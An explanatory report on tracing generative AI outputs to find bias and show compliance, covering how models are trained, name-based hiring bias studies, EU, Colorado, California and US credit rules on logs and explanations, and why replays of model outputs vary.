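# Tracing the Outputs of Generative AI to Find Bias and Show Compliance

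## What tracing an AI output means

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request. Companies use it to draft letters to customers, summarize medical visits and sort job applications, and eventually someone asks where a particular output came from. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct, from records or tests, what produced that output. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of an intergovernmental set of AI principles, says that the people who build and run AI systems should ensure traceability for "datasets, processes and decisions" over a system's whole life. Tracing a dataset that one company collected years ago may take very different work from tracing a decision that another company made last week.

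The company that collected the training dataset is usually the *developer*, which trains the model. The company that made a particular decision is usually the *deployer*, which uses the AI system in its own work and may never have trained a model. EU law also uses the term *provider* for whoever places a model or system on the market.

### How a developer builds a language model

Software that writes text runs on a large language model. The model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates the probability of each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again until the answer is complete. The model calculates these probabilities using numbers called parameters, or weights, and some models have a trillion of them.

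The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes training as a process that starts with random weights. During *pre-training*, the developer feeds in a very large body of text, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model predicts each next token better. This produces a base model, which is fluent but generally unsuited to practical work. *Post-training* then trains the base model further on examples, preferences and rewards so that it follows instructions.

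*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is an unusually complete account of one such build. The team trained its largest model, with about 379 billion parameters, on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in many languages, then on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. In post-training, it used reinforcement learning to make five specialist versions for search, tool use and other kinds of work. In this method, the model attempts a task, a verifier scores the outcome, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one, which took a few minutes, and finished by training the merged model on demonstrations.

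Each training stage adjusted the weights produced by the previous one. This makes an output harder to trace, because the same weights combine the effects of web pages, demonstrations and rewards.

### Why the weights hold no link to their sources

A database keeps each entry in a known place, so a query can return both the entry and a record of its source. A language model has no such entries. Each batch of training text slightly changes many weights, later batches change the same weights again, and ordinary training does not record which text caused which change. The finished model calculates its answer from its weights and the text of the request, without needing access to the training text.

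*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, concludes that a model's parameters do not link back to the training data by default. The sizes alone show this for K2-Horizon. The largest model's weights take up 758 gigabytes, while the training data the team released takes up 21.6 terabytes, more than 28 times as much.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that talk of models "storing" information is more than a metaphor, because the weights encode information about the training data as probabilities for sequences of tokens. At least some of the information is therefore in the model, but without a label that would tie it to a document.

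### The system around the model

Deployers rarely use a model on its own. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents for definitions of the two terms, found the existing definitions muddled, and proposed new ones. It defines a model as the trained parameters plus the architecture, which specifies how to calculate with those parameters. A system is one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration and extra components around them. The EU AI Act makes much the same distinction, since a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

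Suppose an employer buys access to a developer's language model to help screen job applications. The assistant it builds has a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each request. These contain the employer's criteria and direct the model to write a short summary and recommend whether to interview or reject the applicant. For each request, *retrieval* software fetches the job description and a page of the employer's hiring guide and gives them to the model with the application. A temperature setting controls how random the choice of each token is. A filter blocks any output that mentions an applicant's health. A recruiter then reads the summary and recommendation and decides whether to interview the applicant.

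In such a system, "source" can mean either a retrieved document or a training document. The hiring guide is a retrieved document. A log can show that the assistant fetched it for this applicant, and anyone with access can open the page and read it. A blog post about recruitment that the developer collected for pre-training is a training document. It does not appear in any log of the request, and any claim that it shaped the output is an inference about causes. Sun and colleagues group training data with the model and retrieved data with the system.

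Even a document recorded in the log may not have affected the output. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) describes experiments that compared the influence of documents and users' statements with that of knowledge the models had already learned. Across 54 combinations of model and dataset, learned knowledge accounted for an average of 44.3% of the measured influence on whether the model answered correctly. For OpenAI's GPT-4o family, which is now old, the share was 77.1%. The log therefore proves that the model received the hiring guide, but showing that the guide affected the output requires a test, such as running the request again without it.

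Sources that a chatbot looks up after writing its answer are even weaker evidence. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that such citations only simulate tracing. The search finds pages that would justify the answer, but the answer may have come from somewhere else.

### Bias as a pattern in many outputs

Bias is a systematic difference, not justified by the task, in how outputs treat or describe groups of people. The invented assistant would be justified in turning down applicants without a nursing licence for a nursing post, but it would be biased if it kept describing the same career as "steady" under one group's names and "impressive" under another's. Bias can occur without prejudice or discriminatory intent, according to NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the US standards agency's risk framework. Finding the cause of a bias therefore does not necessarily mean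 finding someone to blame.

Some outputs, such as slurs, are harmful on their own. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) calls this instance harm and distinguishes it from distributional harm, which is visible only across many outputs. For example, the phrase "he was a doctor" is harmless by itself, but a model may well do harm if it makes doctors male more often than any other gender when the context doesn't specify gender.

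Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) show the same for hiring decisions in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants who were identical except for their names, one distinctively Black and one distinctively White, and asked whether each applicant should get a phone screen. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in about 94% of pairs. It said yes to only the applicant with the White name in 953 pairs, and to only the one with the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in the rate of yes answers, too large to attribute to chance.

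Nearly a third of the pairs with differing answers ran against the overall pattern, so an honest investigator who saw only one of those pairs would have concluded that the model favoured Black applicants. The result also depends a good deal on the model. Every model in the study from 2024 or later showed either no reliable gap or a gap of at most 3.01 points in favour of Black names.

The definition leaves out a related effect. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models, all small or old by current standards, write nearly a million summaries of synthetic résumés, varying only the applicant's name. Average length and tone hardly changed. The wording varied with the name slightly more than random variation between runs would explain, and differences in the sentence assessing the applicant affected simulated hiring decisions. No group consistently gained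 or lost, but an individual applicant could still miss an interview they would have got under another name. Nghiem and colleagues call this symmetric instability and distinguish it from directional bias, which standard audits look for.

### Three questions under one word

Suppose that an applicant complains to the invented employer about a rejection, and that a manager who looks into it notices that applicants with certain names get interviews less often. A request to "trace" the problem could then mean any of these:

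1. What happened when the system produced this output?
2. Which part of the system causes the pattern?
3. Which training data caused it?

The employer needs an *output record*, a stored log entry that holds the output together with everything needed to reconstruct it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the scenario of a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank has to establish which version of the model was running, which prompt templates and generation settings were active, and who approved them. In many organizations that information is scattered across configuration files, software logs and email threads. The record should also include what people did with the output. In another of the paper's scenarios, a health system reviewing an assistant that drafts clinical notes has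 to know how often clinicians accepted the drafts with minimal edits.

Only the deployer can keep such records, because it runs the system, and it has to make them when the output is produced. It depends on other organizations for some entries. For example, it cannot identify the model version unless the developer gives each version a distinct name. Ojewale and colleagues want audit trails that still work with partial information, since no single organization controls a model's whole life cycle.

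A *component test* looks for the part of the system responsible for a bias by changing one part at a time and checking whether the bias changes. The invented employer could rewrite the system prompt, remove the hiring guide or swap in another model, and rerun the same applications each time. A deployer can test every part it controls this way. It can also establish that the bought-in model is responsible, but not why. Such findings may determine who is held responsible for the result. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app over obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because the components around the model had led it to produce the material.

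*Training data attribution* estimates which training examples caused a model's behaviour, sometimes with formulas known as influence functions. A *retraining test* involves training the model again without the suspected data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Both require the training data, which an employer that rents a model over the internet does not have. Usually only the developer can use these methods, though outside researchers can too in the rare case of a release as open as K2-Horizon. Even access to the data does not guarantee an answer. *NanoKnow* (2026) states that where in the pre-training data a model picked up a given piece of knowledge "remains an open research question".

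*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI had to work through several of these layers to trace a harmless quirk. Its models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A perfect record of any one answer would have shown nothing wrong, but counting showed that "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT after one release.

The search then led to the system prompt for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Answers in that personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly eighty times the rate elsewhere. Creatures also appeared without the prompt, so it could not be the whole cause. OpenAI's researchers compared outputs from training and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with creature words. They also found many goblin mentions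 in the post-training examples for a later model.

A customer could have counted the model's mentions of goblins and told it to stop. OpenAI did this in its coding tool for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone knew the cause. A scoring rule that rewarded the model during training had set off the habit, and no customer could have found that rule. Searching the training data for web pages about goblins would not have revealed it either. Asking which training data caused an output is therefore slightly too narrow, because a developer has to look at the rewards as well as the texts.

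### Transparency, traceability and explanation

Transparency means disclosing information about a model or system to users, customers, regulators or the public. An organization can have transparency without traceability, or traceability without transparency. For example, a developer may publish a long description of its model but be unable to establish what produced a particular rejection. An employer may keep full logs of every output without showing them to anyone.

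An explanation is an account of how or why a system arrived at an output, in terms a person can follow. Hohensinner and colleagues describe explaining as an active process, often done after the fact, and list fidelity among its requirements. The easiest explanation to obtain is the one the model itself writes, but its fidelity is a real concern. If the recruiter asks the invented assistant why it recommended rejection, the reply is another generated text, which may be persuasive but wrong about the cause.

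Official texts define these terms differently. In Recital 27 of the EU AI Act, transparency covers building and using AI systems in ways that allow "appropriate traceability and explainability", and telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. In NIST's scheme, transparency can show "what happened" in a system, explainability can show "how" it made a decision, and interpretability can show "why". A rule or contract that demands "transparency" may therefore require a public notice, a log file or a reasoned account of one decision, and only the detailed requirements show which.

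## What laws require organizations to record and explain

The EU AI Act's main record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, so it would almost certainly cover the invented employer's screening assistant. The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people.

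Under the Act, a company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is the provider, even if only its own staff use it. The invented employer built its own assistant, so it would probably owe a provider's duties as well as a deployer's. If it had bought a finished screening product, the seller would owe most of the provider's duties.

### Documentation, logs and instructions

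Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date. Article 18 requires the provider to hold it for ten years. Annex IV sets out the contents, which include the system's architecture, the main design choices, and dated and signed test reports. Where relevant, the documentation must also describe where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, lets small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger "small mid-caps" use a simplified form.

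The invented employer could document its own prompt and filter, but it could not describe the training data of a model it rents. To address this gap, Article 25(4) of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The amendments added fines for breaching this duty. The parties must still negotiate how much the model developer will reveal about its training data, and an employer with one small contract has little leverage.

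Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must capture events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the provider and deployer need to monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum entries only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

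A screening assistant must therefore have logs, but Article 12 does not name any fields they must contain. Leaving out the prompt and the output would be risky, because a deployer can hardly monitor a system's recommendations without a record of them, though a provider could argue that timestamps, errors and version changes are enough.

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. But an employer's logs would contain applicants' personal data, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids keeping in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. The employer therefore needs a reason for whatever period it chooses, and possible future need is a weak justification.

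Article 13 requires providers to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions with it. The instructions cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and how to collect and interpret its logs. Where applicable, they also cover its performance for particular groups of people and any features that help explain an output. The invented employer is both provider and deployer, so it would write these instructions for its own recruiters.

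### When the AI Act's duties begin

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament and Council attributed the postponement to delays with technical standards and national authorities.

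Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a provider lawfully sold even one unit before that date, it can keep selling the same type and model. Even so, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

This exception suits a hosted language model much less well than a machine that a factory builds unchanged for years, because developers retire old model versions. The invented employer may have to move its assistant to a new version in 2028. The amendments do not settle whether replacing the model but keeping the prompt is a significant change in design. It probably is if the assistant starts making different recommendations, so an employer would be unwise to rely on the exception.

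### Explaining a decision in the EU

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of output from most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even when a human makes the decision, so it would cover the applicant whom a recruiter rejects after reading the invented assistant's recommendation.

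Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendments postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The exception for existing systems is also worded to cover the whole Regulation, not just the postponed sections. An applicant who relied on Article 86 in December 2026 would therefore have a weak but not hopeless case.

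The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, already gives people a narrower right. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. For these decisions, Articles 13 to 15 require the organization in control of the data to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Article 22 may therefore still apply to the invented employer if a recruiter approves nearly every recommendation.

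In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court explained what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too weak. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

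Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company making that claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests case by case. National law cannot set a general rule denying access to protect trade secrets.

The judgment concerned a credit score, but its reasoning fits a language model well. Nobody can state the formula for a rejection in terms an applicant would understand. But the employer in the example could change one fact in the application, such as a missing certificate, and rerun the request several times to see whether the recommendation changes. Asking the model to explain its recommendation would be much easier, but probably would not satisfy the words "actually applied".

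### Colorado and California

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, and states have taken different approaches. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so companies are still preparing for it in December 2026. The firm warned in May that a pending lawsuit by xAI could delay that date, but Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still listed it on 20 November.

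The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about a job, home, loan or other important opportunity. The output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor. The law doesn't cover a tool that only summarizes applications for a human reader, but it does cover the invented assistant, because the assistant also recommends whether to interview the applicant.

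Deployers must tell people beforehand that they use such technology, and a prominent public notice is enough. Within thirty days of a rejection or other adverse outcome, the deployer must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. It must also explain how the person can correct wrong data, ask for a human review, and find out the system's name, version and developer and where the personal data came from. Both developers and deployers must keep records that demonstrate compliance for at least three years. The statute gives version identifiers and changelogs as examples. It does not mention outputs, but a deployer that has not kept the system's recommendation will struggle to prove that it described the technology's role accurately.

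The invented employer would have fewer duties in Colorado than in the EU, because Colorado does not treat a company as a developer if it builds a system only for internal use. It might also get less help from its suppliers. A component supplier counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed or contracted the component for use in covered decisions and actually knew about that use. The supplier of a general-purpose model may well fall outside this definition. The employer would then have to explain the assistant's role without a legal right to any documentation.

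The detail required in a notice depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the notice to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome in specific terms. If a system inferred an applicant's socioeconomic status from their work history and address, and this contributed to the rejection, the notice would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. That is reasonable for a scoring formula, but an employer using a language model may have no reliable way to know what the model inferred.

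The department published a revised draft on 6 October and told businesses that it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise was not binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The complaint about timing is fair, since the final rules will arrive only shortly before the duties begin. However, until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company sixty days to fix a fixable violation, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. Individuals cannot sue under the new law, though they keep their rights under existing discrimination law.

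One of California's two sets of rules covers employment. These regulations have been in force since 1 October 2025 and apply to employers with five or more workers. They cover automated systems that make employment decisions or help people make them, so having a person review the output does not exempt an employer. Employers must keep the system's inputs and outputs for four years, along with any data used to develop or customize the system for that employer.

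Businesses must comply with the state's privacy regulations on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. The regulations cover only businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, deal in personal information on a large scale, or depend on such dealings for revenue. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, they apply only when technology substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if the invented employer's recruiter understands the recommendation, considers it along with other relevant information and has the power to decide otherwise. If they do apply, the applicant can ask for the specific output, the parameters that produced it and an explanation of how the business used it.

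### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act dates from the 1970s, and its implementing rule, Regulation B, requires a creditor that turns down an application to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The creditor cannot simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation makes no exception for complicated models. For consumer credit, lenders must generally keep the application and the information they used to evaluate it for 25 months after notifying the applicant. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an additional notice when the refusal relies on a credit report.

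Colorado's August draft draws on this tradition, including the example of "internal standards" as an inadequate reason. The Colorado General Assembly lets a federal credit notice serve as the state notice if it also meets the state's requirements.

The main duties compare as follows. New York City's bias-audit law is missing because it requires published test results, not records of individual decisions.

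| Law | Who it binds | What to keep or explain | Retention | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Arts. 11 and 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Technical documentation; instructions for deployers | 10 years | 2 December 2027 (stand-alone); 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
| EU AI Act, Arts. 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | At least 6 months | Same dates |
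| EU AI Act, Art. 86 | Deployers of most Annex III systems | System's role and main elements of the decision, on request | None stated | Formally 2 August 2026; doubtful effect before December 2027 |
| GDPR, Arts. 13–15 and 22 | Organizations in control of personal data | Logic, significance and consequences of solely automated decisions | No longer than the purpose requires | 25 May 2018 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers | Compliance records; notice within 30 days of an adverse outcome | At least 3 years | 1 January 2027 |
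| California employment rules | Employers with 5 or more workers | Inputs, outputs and customization data | 4 years | 1 October 2025 |
| California privacy rules | Businesses above a size or data threshold | Notice before use; output and logic on request | 24 months for records of requests | 1 January 2027 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Creditors | Specific principal reasons for refusal | 25 months (consumer credit) | In force since the 1970s |

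### Do any of these rules reach the training documents?

These laws require organizations to record and explain how a system operated, and some also require them to describe the training data as a whole. None requires them to trace an individual output to the training documents that shaped it.

Article 12 of the AI Act refers to "traceability of the functioning of a high-risk AI system". The only source it mentions for a particular output is the reference database used in biometric identification. The system consults that database at the time of use, so the database is comparable to the invented assistant's hiring guide rather than a training document.

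A provider can meet the Act's requirements on logs, documentation and training data without explaining any particular rejection. Article 10 requires providers to examine training datasets for likely biases, and the new Article 4a allows them to process sensitive personal data for this purpose under strict conditions. A lawyer could cite recital 71 in support of a wider duty, because it links traceability to information about how a system was developed, which includes its training data, as well as how it performs. But the recital calls for logs and technical documentation, and Annex IV covers descriptions of datasets, not records that trace an output to a particular training document.

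The American rules are no more demanding on this point. Colorado requires developers to describe the categories of their training data "to the extent known". The August draft would also require enough detail for a meaningful understanding of the data, including whether it was sensitive or biometric. Separate laws on training-data disclosure also require summaries of whole collections.

California's employment regulations come closer in practice. They would require the invented employer to keep its past hiring decisions for four years if it had trained its model further on them. An investigator would then at least have the documents that a tracing method needs. The regulations do not require anyone to use such a method, and they do not cover the web pages that the original developer used to train the model.

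Article 15(1)(g) of the GDPR may be an exception for outputs that contain personal data. It entitles people to "any available information" about the source of their personal data when an organization did not collect it from them. If the invented assistant added a false claim about an applicant that was not in the application or any retrieved document, the applicant could ask where the claim came from. In 2024 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI partly on the ground that the company could not say where ChatGPT's data about a person came from. The word "available" probably limits the duty to information that the organization already has or can readily find. The right also covers only personal data about the person asking, so it would not help an applicant learn which training texts led a model to prefer certain names.

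Authorities can obtain more information than applicants can. Article 74 of the AI Act gives market surveillance authorities access to the documentation and training datasets of high-risk systems where they need it for their work. The European Parliament and Council's new version of Article 77 lets equality bodies obtain documentation through those authorities. A regulator could use this access to commission a tracing study, even though the provider has no duty to conduct one.

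Companies may also have a financial reason to find the cause of a bias. In a discrimination case under Colorado law, the court decides how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer, and a company generally cannot use a contract to shift liability for its own discriminatory acts to the other. An employer that can show the bias was already in the model it bought has a better argument than one that can only show it kept its logs. It does not need to identify a training document to show this.

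### How frameworks and standards fit in

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and recommends documenting systems, risks and responsibilities. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organization, and outside auditors can certify companies against it. Certification is evidence of orderly procedures, but it does not prove that a particular log is complete or that a rejected applicant received a truthful explanation.

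Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. This applies only once the European standards bodies have adopted the standard and the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. An ISO/IEC standard does not create this presumption on its own. Late standards were therefore a reason to delay the Act, since Article 12 does not specify what most logs must contain and providers were waiting for more detail.

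In the United States, whether following a voluntary framework gives a company a legal defence depends on the state. Colorado's 2024 law offered a defence to companies that followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 and fixed the violations they found, but the 2026 replacement mentions neither. A Texas law in force since January 2026 offers a similar defence to companies that substantially comply with NIST's profile for generative AI. Buyers can also make a voluntary framework binding by writing it into a contract, and federal procurement rules set separate requirements for AI vendors.

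## Recording an output so that it can be reconstructed

An output record has to capture inputs that soon change, such as the hiring guide or the system prompt, because someone may have edited them by the next morning. The AI Act doesn't specify what most logs must contain. Two standards that could fill the gap, ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, were still drafts when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) described them in June 2026.

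The closest thing to a common format is *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes how software reports its own activity. The conventions define fields for recording a call to a model, such as the model requested, the model that responded and the temperature, but these fields are still marked as under development. The deployer has to add a record of what its own filter and staff did.

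### A complete record

The table shows a record from the invented employer's screening assistant for one application for a nursing post. Every entry is invented, and long texts appear only in part.

| Field | Invented entry | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Record 20417, application 3381, 3 December 2026, 14:02 UTC | Which decision does this record belong to? |
| Model version | Requested and returned: model-x-2026-08-14 | Did the behaviour begin with a new model? |
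| System prompt | Version 12, approved 4 November by the head of recruitment | Which instructions applied, and who authorized them? |
| User input | Full text of the résumé and cover letter | What did the model know about the applicant? |
| Retrieved passages | Job description 118, version 3; hiring guide, page 7, September version; full text of both | Did a document introduce the criterion behind the rejection? |
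| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.3; seeds 5512 and 5513; limit of 400 tokens | Could chance explain the result? |
| Tool calls | None | Did outside data or another program affect the output? |
| Raw output | Draft 1: "two-year gap for medical treatment … reject." Draft 2: "eight years on wards, then a two-year gap … reject." | What did the model write before anyone changed it? |
| Filter actions | Health rule, version 5, blocked draft 1 and passed draft 2 | Did the filter hide or cause a problem? |
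| Human edits | Recruiter 14 opened draft 2 for 40 seconds and changed nothing | Did a person really review the recommendation? |
| Final decision | Reject, 14:09; reason entered: "less recent experience" | What happened to the applicant, and on what stated ground? |
| Hashes | Previous record: 9c41…; this record: e07b… | Has anyone altered the log since? |

In this case, the recruiter saw a summary that mentioned a gap but not an illness. The filter had blocked the draft that mentioned treatment, but the model wrote the second draft from the same résumé and again recommended rejection. It may have counted the illness against the applicant, or only the gap, or neither. The employer can investigate by rerunning the application without the medical detail, but it would have no reason to do so if it had logged only the summary and not the raw output.

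The log needs two entries for the model, the name used in the request and the version that ran, because the name may be an alias that the vendor points to different versions over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the company moved its "chat-latest" alias to a new version on 24 November, after earlier moves in August and October. If the log contains only the alias, an investigator has to work out the version from the date.

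A link to page 7 of the hiring guide opens the current page, which may have changed since the output was generated, so the record needs the passage itself or a permanent copy of the version used. Recording "None" under tool calls is also useful when there were none, because a blank field could mean that the logging failed.

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, but a deployer can store only what the vendor returns. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that Claude Haiku 5.5 omits its reasoning text by default and provides a summary on request. A summary may suggest what to test, but it does not prove what caused the output.

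### Why a replay may give a different answer

To replay an output, the employer sends the recorded request to the model again. Replays are useful for testing what caused an output, but they often produce different text. The employer doesn't need one to prove what the recruiter received, since the stored output already shows that.

Random sampling is one reason that repeating a request can produce a different output. It affects any request with a temperature above zero. Some vendors accept a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, but Microsoft warns users of its reproducible-output feature that responses may vary even when the seed and the "system fingerprint" are both the same. OpenAI says the fingerprint identifies the combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings that produced a response, so it is worth storing where a vendor provides it.

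Newer models give customers less control over sampling. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, and Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.8 returns an error if a customer changes the default temperature. For such models, the customer can record only that the vendor's defaults applied in the sampling field.

A practical way to measure the role of chance is to replay the request many times and count the outcomes. Suppose the invented employer runs application 3381 twenty times and the model recommends rejection in 14 runs. The best estimate of the rejection rate is 70%, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 48% to 85%. With 140 rejections in 200 runs, it would narrow to about 63% to 76%. The employer would then know that chance played a large part, since the model would recommend an interview for the same application roughly three times in ten.

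### Rounding and the other customers on the server

Setting the temperature to zero removes random draws by making the software choose the most probable token every time, but the output usually still isn't repeatable. Computers store the numbers used to calculate the probabilities with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

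Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to the way servers batch requests. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The hypothetical employer's result can therefore depend on how many requests the vendor's other customers are sending. The difference is usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and every later token is then generated from different text.

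The lab asked one model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were the same. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

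The same approach works in other serving software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of 50 trials each, in which the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs and the deterministic mode always produced one. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed deals with random sampling, while deterministic serving deals with numerical differences. An organization that wants exact replays needs both, and only whoever runs the server can provide deterministic serving. A deployer could run the server itself if it uses a model whose weights it can download.

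It would also have to record the hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and version of the graphics chips can change responses. Models that reason at length are most affected, because a rounding difference in an early token can change all the reasoning that follows.

These effects matter most in close cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities near 0 or 1 varied negligibly between runs, but those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. A replay will probably give the same recommendation for an applicant whom the model would almost always reject, but it may give a different one for a borderline applicant, who is more likely to complain with good reason.

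### When the vendor changes the model

A vendor may also have changed the system since the original request. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered versioned names, but only two published a central list showing which version each alias stood for. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases of the underlying model in nineteen months. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one named. The review relied on public documents and ordinary access, so it measured what the companies disclose rather than how carefully they manage versions internally.

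The first remedy is to request a fixed version instead of an alias, which helps a good deal but does not prevent every change. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a model name stay the same, but says that updates to request routing, safety classifiers or sampling logic can still cause minor differences in behaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-processing bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna without renaming them, and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. If the invented assistant had used one of these models to read scanned certificates, it might have read the same certificate differently before and after the fix, with the same model name in both records.

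A deployer can watch for such changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and asked for one token back. They compared the probabilities of the most likely tokens rather than the token returned, averaging 24 requests at a time to smooth out rounding noise. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with downloadable weights, which customers might expect to be more stable. They found none in the 19 OpenAI models they tracked.

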